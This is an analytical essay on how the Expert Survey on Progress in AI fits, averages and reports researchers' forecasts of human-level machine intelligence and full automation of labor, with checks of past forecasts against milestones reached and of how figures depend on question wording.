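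Squared error barely penalises the curve for missing her 90% answer. At year 150 the curve is 10 percentage points too high, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum, and it can't add more because no probability exceeds 100%. A gamma curve through her last two answers would give about 38% at year 10 instead of 10%, which adds about 0.08. Her 90% answer therefore has little effect on the best fit. The same can happen to a 10% answer, since a curve can be at most 10 points too low there. A miss at the 50% answer can add far more, and Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve fits one answer poorly, it is never the 50% answer.

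In one real case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The odds went from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski prefers a different measure of error, the log loss, which for each answer is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. If p is 90%, the second term grows without limit as q approaches 100%, so the fit can't disregard the answer cheaply. He estimates that squared error fits more than 15% of the data extremely badly. Respondents never saw their curves, so they had no chance to object.

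He then repeated the analysis with the log loss, with other standard curves such as the Weibull, and with "flexible" curves of his own that pass through all three answers exactly. None of this changed the aggregate much, and he says he doesn't fully understand why, because the errors looked systematic. The cap on the errors may be part of the reason. If 15% of the curves are up to 10 points too high in some year, the average of all the curves is at most 1.5 points too high.

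### Averaging probabilities or years

The team averages the curves by taking the mean probability in each year:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, use the term vertical averaging for taking the mean of the curves' heights, which are the probabilities for a given year. Horizontal averaging takes the mean of the years in which the curves reach a given probability.

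Suppose one forecaster is fairly sure HLMI will arrive around 2035 and another that it will arrive around 2095. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve that climbs to about 50% by the middle of the century, stays nearly flat for a while and then climbs again. Averaging their years gives a curve that climbs only once, around 2065, a year both consider unlikely.

Averaging probabilities and averaging years give the same average date, but averaging years always gives a narrower spread, as Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They worried that averaging probabilities makes the combined forecast too uncertain. If every forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, the curve produced by averaging their probabilities is too wide.

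The evidence on which method is more accurate is mixed. According to Taylor and Meng, averaging forecast values (here, years) did better for professional forecasts of the economy, while averaging probabilities did better across many studies of expert judgment. Some studies of electricity prices favored one method and some the other. Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a slanted line, using the slope that would have worked best in the past. This isn't possible for HLMI, which has no past cases to learn from.

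Averaging years isn't practical for ESPAI because a few enormous answers, such as those meaning "never", dominate the mean. The mean answer for the 50% date of FAOL was about 784,000 years, although half the answers were 70 years or less.

### The mean and the median

Adamczewski replaces the mean probability in each year with the median. With only two respondents, these are the same number, so it takes at least three to see the difference:

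| Year | Early | Middle | Late | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 60% | 5% | 1% | 22% | 5% |
| 2043 | 90% | 30% | 3% | 41% | 30% |
| 2053 | 99% | 60% | 6% | 55% | 60% |
| 2073 | 100% | 90% | 15% | 68% | 90% |

If we draw straight lines between these years, both aggregates reach 50% in about 2050. But the mean passes 20% by 2033, while the median reaches it in about 2039. The median reaches 80% in about 2066, when the mean is still below 70%.

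In the early years, most people's probabilities are close to zero, so the few people who disagree strongly can only pull the mean up. In the later years, most probabilities are close to 100%, and the people who disagree can only pull it down. Neither group affects the median much, so it starts below the mean and ends above it. Adamczewski found this pattern in all six milestones he plotted, including truck driving and surgery.

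Adamczewski suspected that taking the median year at each probability always gives the same curve as taking the median probability at each year, and asked readers for a proof. Hora and colleagues had already proved this under certain conditions in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013). They also showed that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are well calibrated and independent of one another. This result gives little reason to prefer the median here, because AI researchers read many of the same papers, so their answers are probably not independent, and nobody has shown that they are well calibrated about HLMI.

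A median can be unstable when opinion splits into two camps, as it does on the probability of FAOL by late this century. Suppose 51 people give a probability of 5% and 50 people give 95%. If one person switches from 5% to 95%, the median jumps from 5% to 95%, while the mean moves by less than one percentage point. Adamczewski calls the mean a reasonable option and reports "very low" confidence that the median is better.

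### Why one answer of 0% can decide everything

Some forecasters recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each of the n probabilities to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. Their geometric mean is about 0.034, which converts to a probability of 3.2%. The ordinary mean of the two forecasts is 5.5%.

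The geometric mean of odds is attractive because it responds more than the ordinary mean to changes in extreme forecasts. Suppose one forecast is 10% and the other falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. The ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reply to this recommendation, argues that someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and has no idea which to trust, should average the probabilities. If each expert is equally likely to be the right one to follow, the listener's probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean is better suited to cases where the more extreme forecaster knows more.

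The method fails on ESPAI data whichever side of that argument is right. It multiplies the odds together, so a single answer of 0%, which means odds of zero, sets the aggregate to 0% regardless of the other answers. A single answer of 100% means infinite odds and sets it to 100%. If the group includes both, the result is undefined. Such answers are common. At least 15% of the people asked gave HLMI a 0% chance within 10 years, and at least half did so for FAOL.

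Many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. Computers store numbers near zero much more precisely than numbers near one, so they can store a probability of one in a billion billion but round its complement to exactly 100%. This gives very confident optimists an accidental advantage.

Analysts can avoid this by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends on the replacement. If half a group answers 10% and the other half 0%, treating the zeros as 1% gives a geometric mean of 3.2%, while treating them as 0.1% gives 1.0%. Adamczewski tried several limits and found that the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean when he replaced answers below about 10% or above about 90%. Using the ordinary mean is therefore somewhat like distrusting forecasts in those ranges. He finds this odd because the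 fixed-probabilities format asks respondents when the probability will reach 10% and 90%.

### Dates beyond the last question

In the fixed-years format, the FAOL questions stop at 50 years, which is 2073 for the 2023 survey. The mean answer for that horizon was 25%. The published curve reaches 50% in 2116, 43 years after the last date these respondents considered. For these respondents, the increase in probability after 2073 comes from the shape of the gamma curve.

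The shape matters a great deal for someone with late dates. Take a respondent who gives FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and 10% within 50. Several standard curves pass exactly through both answers, and all of them give about half a percent at 10 years:

| Curve | Years until 50% |
|---|---|
| Weibull | about 140 |
| Gamma | about 160 |
| Lognormal | about 230 |

We can't tell from her answers which of these is right. They also fit a curve that levels off at 30% because she thinks FAOL may never happen.

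The aggregate date depends less on extrapolation than hers does, because the people in the fixed-probabilities arm named their 50% year themselves. This may also help explain why changing the type of curve made so little difference to Adamczewski's aggregates. But the standard curves he tried all rise to 100% eventually, so comparing them can't show the effect of assuming that everyone believes FAOL will happen one day.

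A former AI Impacts employee, writing in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, trusts the fitted curves between the respondents' answers but not far beyond them. He adds that the FAOL date has also varied erratically between survey rounds, and he is comfortable rounding "2116" to "maybe never". The later part of the curve deserves even less trust. Under the original method, the chance of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

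### One curve for tasks and occupations

In his December 2024 reanalysis, Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast of when machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations. He pooled both sets of curves and took the median. More people had answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

The table shows his result alongside the two original curves. The third row is an estimate of the result he would have gotten if he had pooled the questions but kept the mean, based on straight lines between the published points.

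| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, mean (estimate) | about 2037 | about 2080 | long after 2110 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL row comes from Adamczewski's table, which gives 2110 for the 50% date where Grace and colleagues give 2116. He quotes 2116 elsewhere in his report. The 2110 could be a copying error, since the 80% date for HLMI is also 2110, or his recalculation may have given a slightly different result. Either way, the estimate for the pooled mean stays at about 2080.

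His 50% date is 26 years later than the HLMI date, almost entirely because he adds the FAOL answers. Using the median instead of the mean makes the gap slightly smaller, since the pooled mean would probably reach 50% a little after 2073. He also notes that his method and the original one give very similar 50% dates when applied to each question separately.

The outer dates, by contrast, depend heavily on the median. Pooling alone would move the 20% date from 2031 to about 2037, and the median accounts for most of the remaining 11 years. His 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the 80% date for either question under the original method. Pooling can't cause that, because the mean of two curves always lies between them. In 2110, the pooled mean would be about 65%, halfway between 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL. The early 80% date must therefore come from the median, with perhaps a small contribution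 from the flexible curves.

The headline date also depends on weighting each question equally. If each respondent counted equally instead, HLMI would get 69% of the weight, because the survey team chose to ask more people that question, and the pooled mean would reach 50% in about 2067 instead of 2080.

The combined curve also hides a wide range of opinion, which Adamczewski shows by shading the middle half of the individual curves. The shaded area runs from 1% to 60% in 2048, when the combined forecast is 20%, and from 25% to 100% in 2103. Of all his changes to the earlier graphs, he is most confident that this shading is an improvement.

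### Whether to combine the questions

Adamczewski's main argument for combining the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that readers will remember a single number whatever the survey team publishes, and that if there are two, they can choose the one that suits them. He looked at 20 articles from the first two pages of Google Scholar results for works citing the 2023 survey's preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

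Seven articles are a small sample, but the imbalance is unlikely to be luck. If authors who reported only one date had picked it by tossing a coin, all six would choose HLMI about one time in 64. The former AI Impacts employee considers HLMI closer to the usual definitions of artificial general intelligence, so an author writing about that subject could have picked it for its meaning rather than because the date suited them. Readers would still not learn that a similar question produced a date 69 years later.

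He also argues that the survey team already combines framings. The 2047 date averages answers from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, although the 50% point is twice as far away in one as in the other. Anyone who objects on principle to combining tasks with occupations should object to this too.

Both formats ask about the same curve, so averaging their answers could bring the result closer to that curve if the formats err in opposite directions. But if respondents understood "all occupations" to mean something more demanding than "every task", 2073 lies between the dates of two different events and isn't an estimate of either.

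Opponents of a combined figure can also argue that researchers may have no underlying belief for it to estimate. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares the gap in the 2016 survey with a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than of "homosexuals". He doubts that anyone thought these were different people. He thinks respondents made up an opinion on the spot and the friendlier word influenced it. He suggests that most AI researchers have thought even less about when machines will do everything, so wording can change their answers more.

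If he is right, the combined date depends on which questions the survey happened to include. If the team had added a third question about 90% of tasks, and people had given earlier dates for it, the combined date would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues conclude more broadly from the framing effects that even the aggregate answer to any one question may not be an accurate guide to what will happen.

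Adamczewski accepts that the separate results should remain available, but thinks some aggregation is necessary to produce anything useful. He argues that scientists routinely average things that are alike in some ways and different in others. This is a good defence of using the combined curve to summarise the answers, but a less convincing one of his suggested description, that "the median expert thinks" full automation is 20% likely by 2048. He acknowledges that this is a simplification, since no expert answered a question about 2048. Each respondent also answered about either tasks or occupations, so no one forecast "all tasks or occupations" as a single event.

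People can still choose a favourite number after the questions are combined, and they now have a third to choose from. A forum post entitled *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* quoted the 2048 and 2103 dates, and its author offered to bet people with short timelines $10,000 that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028. The title is fair to readers who had heard only the HLMI date. But the combined 50% date is later than the HLMI date mainly because of the FAOL answers, which depend most on extrapolation.

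AI Impacts announced the reanalysis in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which describes the changes as improvements. Ten months later, Grace and colleagues still used gamma curves and the mean in their journal report, and gave 2047 and 2116 as separate dates.

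## How the forecasts compare with what has happened

Nobody can check the HLMI dates yet, but every ESPAI round has also asked about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, and AI has since reached some of them. If one question format produced more accurate forecasts of those milestones than the other, that would be some reason to prefer it for HLMI.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

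Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. He used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities format and judged which milestones AI had publicly reached by February 2023. In ESPAI, a task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so he compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what AI had done after 6.5 years.

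| Median chance of being feasible within 5.5 years | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

He counted 10 milestones that AI had reached, and the forecasts implied about 9. Some of the judgments are subjective, so he gives a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the true number.

He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21 when he rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed, so a milestone with a 10% chance at 3 years and 50% at 10 years counted as 10%. He thought the rounding was unfair to the experts, but it makes little difference, since drawing straight lines between the medians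 in his table instead gives 0.22.

Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The experts therefore did well on the overall pace, but their score is weak evidence that they knew which milestones would come first. Levermore tested this by shuffling the forecasts among the milestones once, which gave a score of 0.31. That is worse than the average shuffle, which scores 0.27 with his rounding rule, and about one in nine shuffles does at least as well as the real forecasts.

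He also tested earlier and later dates, which matters for comparing the formats because the other format tends to produce later dates than the fixed-probabilities one. The score worsened to 0.27 when he made every date 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 when he made every date 1.5 times closer. With straight lines instead of rounding, the scores are 0.23 for the later dates, 0.22 for the actual ones and 0.25 for the earlier ones. If three of the milestones he counted as reached were unreached, which is the low end of his interval, the gap between 0.22 and 0.23 would almost vanish or reverse. We therefore can't tell from these 32 milestones whether the experts' dates were right or should have been 1.5 times as far away.

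He couldn't score the fixed-years answers because their shortest horizon was ten years. He checked whether they were later than the fixed-probabilities answers, using ten milestones for which both formats had an answer at ten years. The fixed-years forecasts were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. One of the five was composing a top-forty song, where the median fixed-probabilities answer was a 50% chance within ten years and the median fixed-years answer was 27.5%.

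Levermore concludes that the fixed-years format often gives later forecasts, but not consistently, whereas Grace and colleagues reported a format effect in all their prediction questions. Ten milestones are too few to settle this. If the format made no difference, at least five of the seven milestones that differed between formats would still have later dates in the fixed-years format about 23% of the time. Each milestone also had only 24 to 52 respondents across both formats, so the medians are noisy. The check does show that the doubling of the HLMI dates is a poor guide to any particular milestone.

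The ten-year forecasts from 2016 reached their deadline in mid-2026, so the formats can now be compared directly, though nobody appears to have published a comparison. For example, the fixed-years format gave the top-forty song a 27.5% chance, and the other format gave it 50%. Scored by squared error, where lower is better, the 50% forecast gets 0.25 whatever happens, while the 27.5% forecast gets 0.08 if the event doesn't happen and 0.53 if it does. Over many milestones with these two forecasts, the fixed-years format would score better if fewer than about 39% had happened, and worse if more had.

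### Two mathematics milestones

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The two tasks with the latest forecast dates were both in mathematics, and AI has done one of them and come at least close to doing the other.

| Milestone in the 2023 survey | Date of 50% chance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Reached |
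| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2045 | Reached or nearly so |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | No known demonstration |
| HLMI | 2047 | Not reached |
| Full automation of labor | 2116 | Not reached |

The full wording matters for the first two. In the descriptions Grace and colleagues published, the first requires an AI system to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems and "solve one without more input from humans". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is the most famous result of this kind, but it doesn't quite fit because Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found it with the company's model Claude, supplied plenty of input along the way. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. The proof consists of about 17 million lines in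 Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Claude did much of the work, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

A result from two months earlier fits the milestone much better. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system, along with a version in Lean, that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had given the system all six open Millennium problems, and it solved this one. The agents took about 88 hours, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Solving one problem from a supplied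 list is almost literally what the milestone describes.

A possible objection is that the system may have benefited in training from the work of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, who had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of this work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its tools had helped to improve its models. Even if it had, the milestone's wording allows human mathematics in the training data, because it excludes only further human input after the system receives the list.

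The survey put this milestone 27 years away, but it happened in just under three. A milestone counts as feasible once a lab could achieve it in less than a year, so this one arguably became feasible in late 2025.

The other mathematics milestone requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Torres cites an October 2026 release by OpenAI of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, so AI seems to meet the "routinely and autonomously" condition. There is less evidence about whether AI can choose what to prove. Anthropic describes one case in which Claude failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but found a new related result along the way and volunteered to write it up as a paper.

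The 2016 survey included the same theorem-proving milestone. The median date for a 50% chance of reaching it was 50 years away, the latest of all 32 milestones. The median date for a 10% chance was ten years away, in 2026, so the forecast made arrival by then unlikely but clearly possible. Forecasts made much nearer the time could be badly wrong too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that one week before the proof came out, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

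The 22 milestones that Levermore judged unreached in February 2023 include folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, assembling any LEGO set and beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers. They also include writing a good high-school essay and reading a text aloud like a voice actor, which AI has probably achieved since. No comparable check of the whole list for 2026 seems to exist. Anyone who scores the 2023 answers will have to leave out tasks that AI could already do at the time, because Grace and colleagues asked about every 2016 task again, including any they thought AI had achieved.

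### Why early results favor early dates

Events that happen sooner than expected favor the question format that gave them the earlier date, and they are also the first events that can be scored. In ESPAI, the fixed-probabilities format usually gives the earlier date. The mathematics results therefore seem to count in its favor, but that may be partly because later events can't be scored yet.

Suppose the fixed-probabilities answers give each of ten milestones a 40% chance within seven years, and the fixed-years answers give each a 20% chance. After seven years, two of the ten have happened, exactly as the fixed-years answers implied. The Brier scores are:

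| Milestones scored | Fixed-probabilities (40%) | Fixed-years (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| The two that happened | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| The eight that didn't | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| All ten | 0.20 | 0.16 |

An analyst who scores only the two milestones that have been reached will prefer the fixed-probabilities format, although the other format was right. When an event has happened, the higher forecast always scores better, whatever the true probability was. Analysts can avoid this bias by choosing the milestones and the date in advance and then scoring every milestone, as Levermore did. News reports have this bias because they cover milestones that have been reached, such as solving a Millennium problem, and not those that haven't, such as a robot wiring a house.

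One milestone's early arrival is also weaker evidence about the formats than the size of the forecasting error suggests. The 27-year figure combines both formats, and Grace and colleagues don't give separate figures for this milestone. If the fixed-probabilities answers had implied a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and the fixed-years answers 5%, both groups would have been surprised, and the early arrival would favor the fixed-probabilities format by only 2 to 1. Each similar milestone that failed to arrive by then would favor the fixed-years format by 95 to 90, so about thirteen such failures would cancel the one success.

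That calculation treats the milestones as independent, which they aren't. A single advance in mathematical reasoning can bring several milestones forward at once, so two mathematics results are weaker evidence than two independent tests. By 2023, the forecast errors already clustered by field. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

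Even if every milestone were scored, the results so far would test only the first few years of each curve. The earliest fixed-years answers from the 2023 survey can't be checked until 2033. For HLMI, the two formats differ most at 20 and 40 years, and HLMI also requires machines to do even the hardest task. A forecast could be much too late for mathematics and still be right for the last physical task. Early events also don't favor the same format in every survey. In the survey on machine consciousness, the fixed-years format gave higher near-term probabilities, so an early arrival would favor that format.

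### Forecasts for a single year

Questions about the next twelve months avoid much of this, since all of them come due together. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most questions had a published number as their answer:

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
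| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

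The forecasts for the tests of AI ability were good. Two were almost exactly right, and the others included both overestimates and underestimates. The forecasts about the wider world were much worse. Three further questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three ratings went up. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions is a very small sample.

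The revenue question also shows that background figures can affect the answers. Its starting value of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value, and the same multiple of the later figure would have been about $22 billion. The outdated number could account for roughly 40% of the shortfall, while the rest came from growth that hardly anyone expected.

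LEAP's panel also seems to have underestimated the pace of progress, at least in software. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the Mythos result of May 2026, on tasks of about three hours, was already within the range of the panel's median forecasts for the end of that year.

None of these one-year questions compared the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, but they can help test whether accuracy over one year identifies the people with the best long-range forecasts. Half of the 421 forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI's respondents did. Epoch AI compared this half with the forecasters who expected HLMI later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about HLMI because they disagree about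 how much the tests measure.

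## Testing and reporting how much a figure depends on the question

When a survey includes several versions of a question, analysts can use them to test the claims they draw from the answers. A claim is robust to a design choice if it holds in every version tested. The claim that AI researchers give HLMI an even chance by 2047 isn't robust to the question format, because the 50% point is in 2040 in the fixed-probabilities version and in 2057 in the fixed-years version. The claim that they give it an even chance by 2060 is robust, because both dates are earlier.

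This test covers only the question-design choices that someone has varied. The claim about 2060 fails if the question is about occupations instead of tasks, and we don't know whether it would hold in an untried format. A robust claim can also be false, because the people answering every version of the question could be making the same mistake.

When few people answer each version of a question, their answers can differ by chance, or a real difference can go undetected. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the change to the question had little effect, unless the estimate is precise. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and gave a random half of them an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models. The two halves did not differ significantly (0.03 standard deviations, p = .564),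 and the sample was large enough to make the estimate precise. The 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.08, so the example can have had only a small effect, if any.

### Claims that hold in every version

The table applies the test to claims about levels, thresholds and changes. Unless it gives another year, the figures are from 2023.

| Kind | Claim | What varies | Results | Holds in every version? |
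|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | HLMI has an even chance by 2047 | Question format | 2040, 2057 | No |
| Level | Machines have an even chance of doing all human work by 2100 | Tasks or occupations | 2047, 2116 | No |
| Level | The median respondent gives this at least a 10% chance within 50 years | Format, and tasks or occupations | 10% after 5, 10, 40 and 50 years | Yes, just |
| Level | The median chance of an extinction-level outcome is 5% | Four wordings | 5%, 5%, 5%, 10% | No |
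| Level | That median is at least 5% | Four wordings | 5%, 5%, 5%, 10% | Yes |
| Threshold | At least half of respondents give such an outcome a 10% chance or more | Four wordings | 38%, 41%, 47%, 51% | No |
| Threshold | At least a third do | Four wordings | 38%, 41%, 47%, 51% | Yes |
| Change | HLMI was fewer years away in 2023 than in 2022 | Question format | 29 to 17 years, 46 to 34 years | Yes |
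| Change | The mean chance of an extinction-level outcome fell from 2022 to 2023 | Three wordings | 14% to 9%, 15.7% to 16.2%, 20.5% to 19.4% | No |
| Change | Forecast dates were earlier in 2023 than in 2016 | HLMI or 18 narrower tasks | HLMI earlier, 15 of 18 tasks later | No |

"At least" claims are more robust to question design than exact figures, partly because a weak enough claim will fit any set of answers. "At least a 10% chance within 50 years" is consistent with the answers in all four arms, but it hardly helps anyone planning for the next decade. Analysts should therefore first choose the claim that matters for a decision, and then check whether it is robust.

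The claim about a third of respondents holds after allowing for sampling error as well as wording. The lowest share, 38%, comes from 2,704 people, so its 95% interval starts at about 36%, still above a third. Grace and colleagues report this result as a range, 38% to 51%, "depending on how we asked", which is a good model for reporting other figures. They are less careful about the threshold. Their abstract and chart refer to people who gave at least 10%, but one passage describes the same people as giving more than 10%. So many respondents answer exactly 10% that the two shares could differ widely.

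AI Impacts says the median of at least 5% is robust across question variants and also holds among respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of very advanced AI. But all the variants ask for percentages, so nobody has tested the claim against a question in odds. AI Impacts doubts that the number format matters much here, because someone who means 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This argument is reasonable, but a small bias towards 50% could also produce an answer of 5%.

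The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment don't support the conclusion that researchers grew less worried. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so the 95% interval for its change of +0.5 points is wide, from about −3 to +4. A small fall is possible, but a 5-point fall is unlikely. For the question about losing control of AI, the interval is about −6 to +3, so a 5-point fall is possible.

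### The change from 2022 to 2023

In 2023 the combined date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than it had been a year before. The best check is to compare each arm with the arm that got the same format in the previous round. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gives preliminary figures that make this possible:

| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 2022 | 2023 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
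| Fixed-probabilities | 29 | 17 | 12 |
| Fixed-years | 46 | 34 | 12 |
| Combined | 37 | 24 | 13 |

Grace and colleagues instead point out that even the 2023 arm with the later estimate, at 34 years, is below the combined 2022 figure of 37. But this compares answers to one format with a mixture of both. The 3-year difference understates the 12-year change in the fixed-years arm.

The comparison could also have failed to show the same 12-year drop if the format effect had been larger. Suppose the arms had been 26 years apart instead of 17, at 24 and 50 years in 2022 and at 12 and 38 in 2023. Each arm would still have fallen by 12 years, but the later one would have ended up above the combined 2022 figure of 37.

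The team also tested for a difference between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, using only fixed-probabilities answers so that the comparison was like for like. They used Yuen's test, which drops a set share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the averages of the rest. This helps because in 2022 the team coded "never" as the longest time anyone else had given, and in 2023 as 100 million years, which alone could make ordinary averages differ.

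The average time to a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4, p = .0001). For full automation of labor (FAOL), it fell by 37.5 years (13 to 62, p = .0052). Respondents say how many years away an event is, so the time between the surveys accounts for about 14 months of each fall, well below the low end of both intervals. Grace and colleagues don't report the same test for the fixed-years arm, where the evidence for HLMI is the fall from 46 to 34 years.

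The size of the change depends on whether we measure it in years or as a percentage of the remaining time. The combined dates moved 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for FAOL, but the remaining time shrank by about 35% in both cases. By contrast, the dates moved 12 years in both HLMI question formats, but the remaining time fell by 41% in one and 26% in the other.

The narrower tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks in both rounds, the combined date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. In the fixed-probabilities arm, 27 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and five moved later. Seven of the moves to earlier dates are significant at the 5% level, and none of the moves to later dates is. Chance alone would produce about one significant move to an earlier date. But only one of the seven tasks, writing a best-selling novel or story, has an interval (2.4 to 9.7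 years) entirely above the 14 months that passed between the rounds.

Comparing the same format in both rounds rules out a change of wording as the cause, but the respondents were still different people. In 2023 the team invited authors from four more venues. Their combined HLMI date was within about three months of the date from authors at the original two venues. For FAOL the groups differed by about 6 years, which is too little to explain a fall of 37 years. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, would remove the problem. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the team recontacted people from earlier surveys and gave them the questions they had answered before, so that it could compare the same researchers over time.

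### Longer comparisons, and answers that stay the same

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, draws on surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. It concludes that the direction of change is robust but exact dates are highly sensitive to definitions and methods. This conclusion holds for the change in ESPAI from 2022 to 2023.

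The direction of change from 2016 to 2023 is less clear. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL moved earlier, but the 10% date for HLMI moved later, from 2025 to 2027. Grace and colleagues also report later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compare with the 2016 survey, and for three of the four named jobs.

Some of these later dates don't mean that people thought the event was further off. Someone who answers "8 years" in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys moves her date from 2024 to 2031 without changing her answer. The 10% point for HLMI moved from 2025 to 2027, but it was 9 years away in 2016 and 4 years away in 2023. A report on changes should give both the date and the number of years remaining.

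Other answers have barely changed since 2016. Respondents estimated how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after HLMI arrives. In all three rounds, the median was 20% for within two years and 80% for within thirty years, and between 225 and 339 people answered each time. Grace and colleagues call the results of their questions about an "intelligence explosion" remarkably stable.

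This stability shows little about how much the answers depend on the wording, because the wording was the same each time. If mentioning a tenfold increase in the question raises everyone's answer by 15 points, it will do so in every round, and the median will stay the same. The surveys did not give different respondents different wordings of these questions, so the size of any wording effect is unknown.

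A stable median can also hide changes in the answers. On the question of whether an argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, the median answer stayed at "about even chance". But according to AI Impacts, the share answering "likely" rose from 17% in 2016 to 26% in 2022, while the share choosing the highest category fell from 12% to 7%.

### What to print beside a figure

Readers need the details in the table to judge how much a figure depends on the question, so a report should include them. The table is filled in for HLMI in 2023, with the question wording taken from AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire.

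| Detail | Fixed-probabilities | Fixed-years |
|---|---|---|
| Question, after the full definition of HLMI | "How many years until you expect: a 50% probability of HLMI existing?" | "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 20 years?" |
| Instruction | Assume no major disruption to science | The same |
| Points offered | 10%, 50%, 90% | 10, 20, 40 years |
| Usable answers | 875 | 837 |
| Median answers | 5, 20, 50 years | 10%, 30%, 50% |
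| Sampling margin for the middle answer | About 2 years either way | About 3 points either way |
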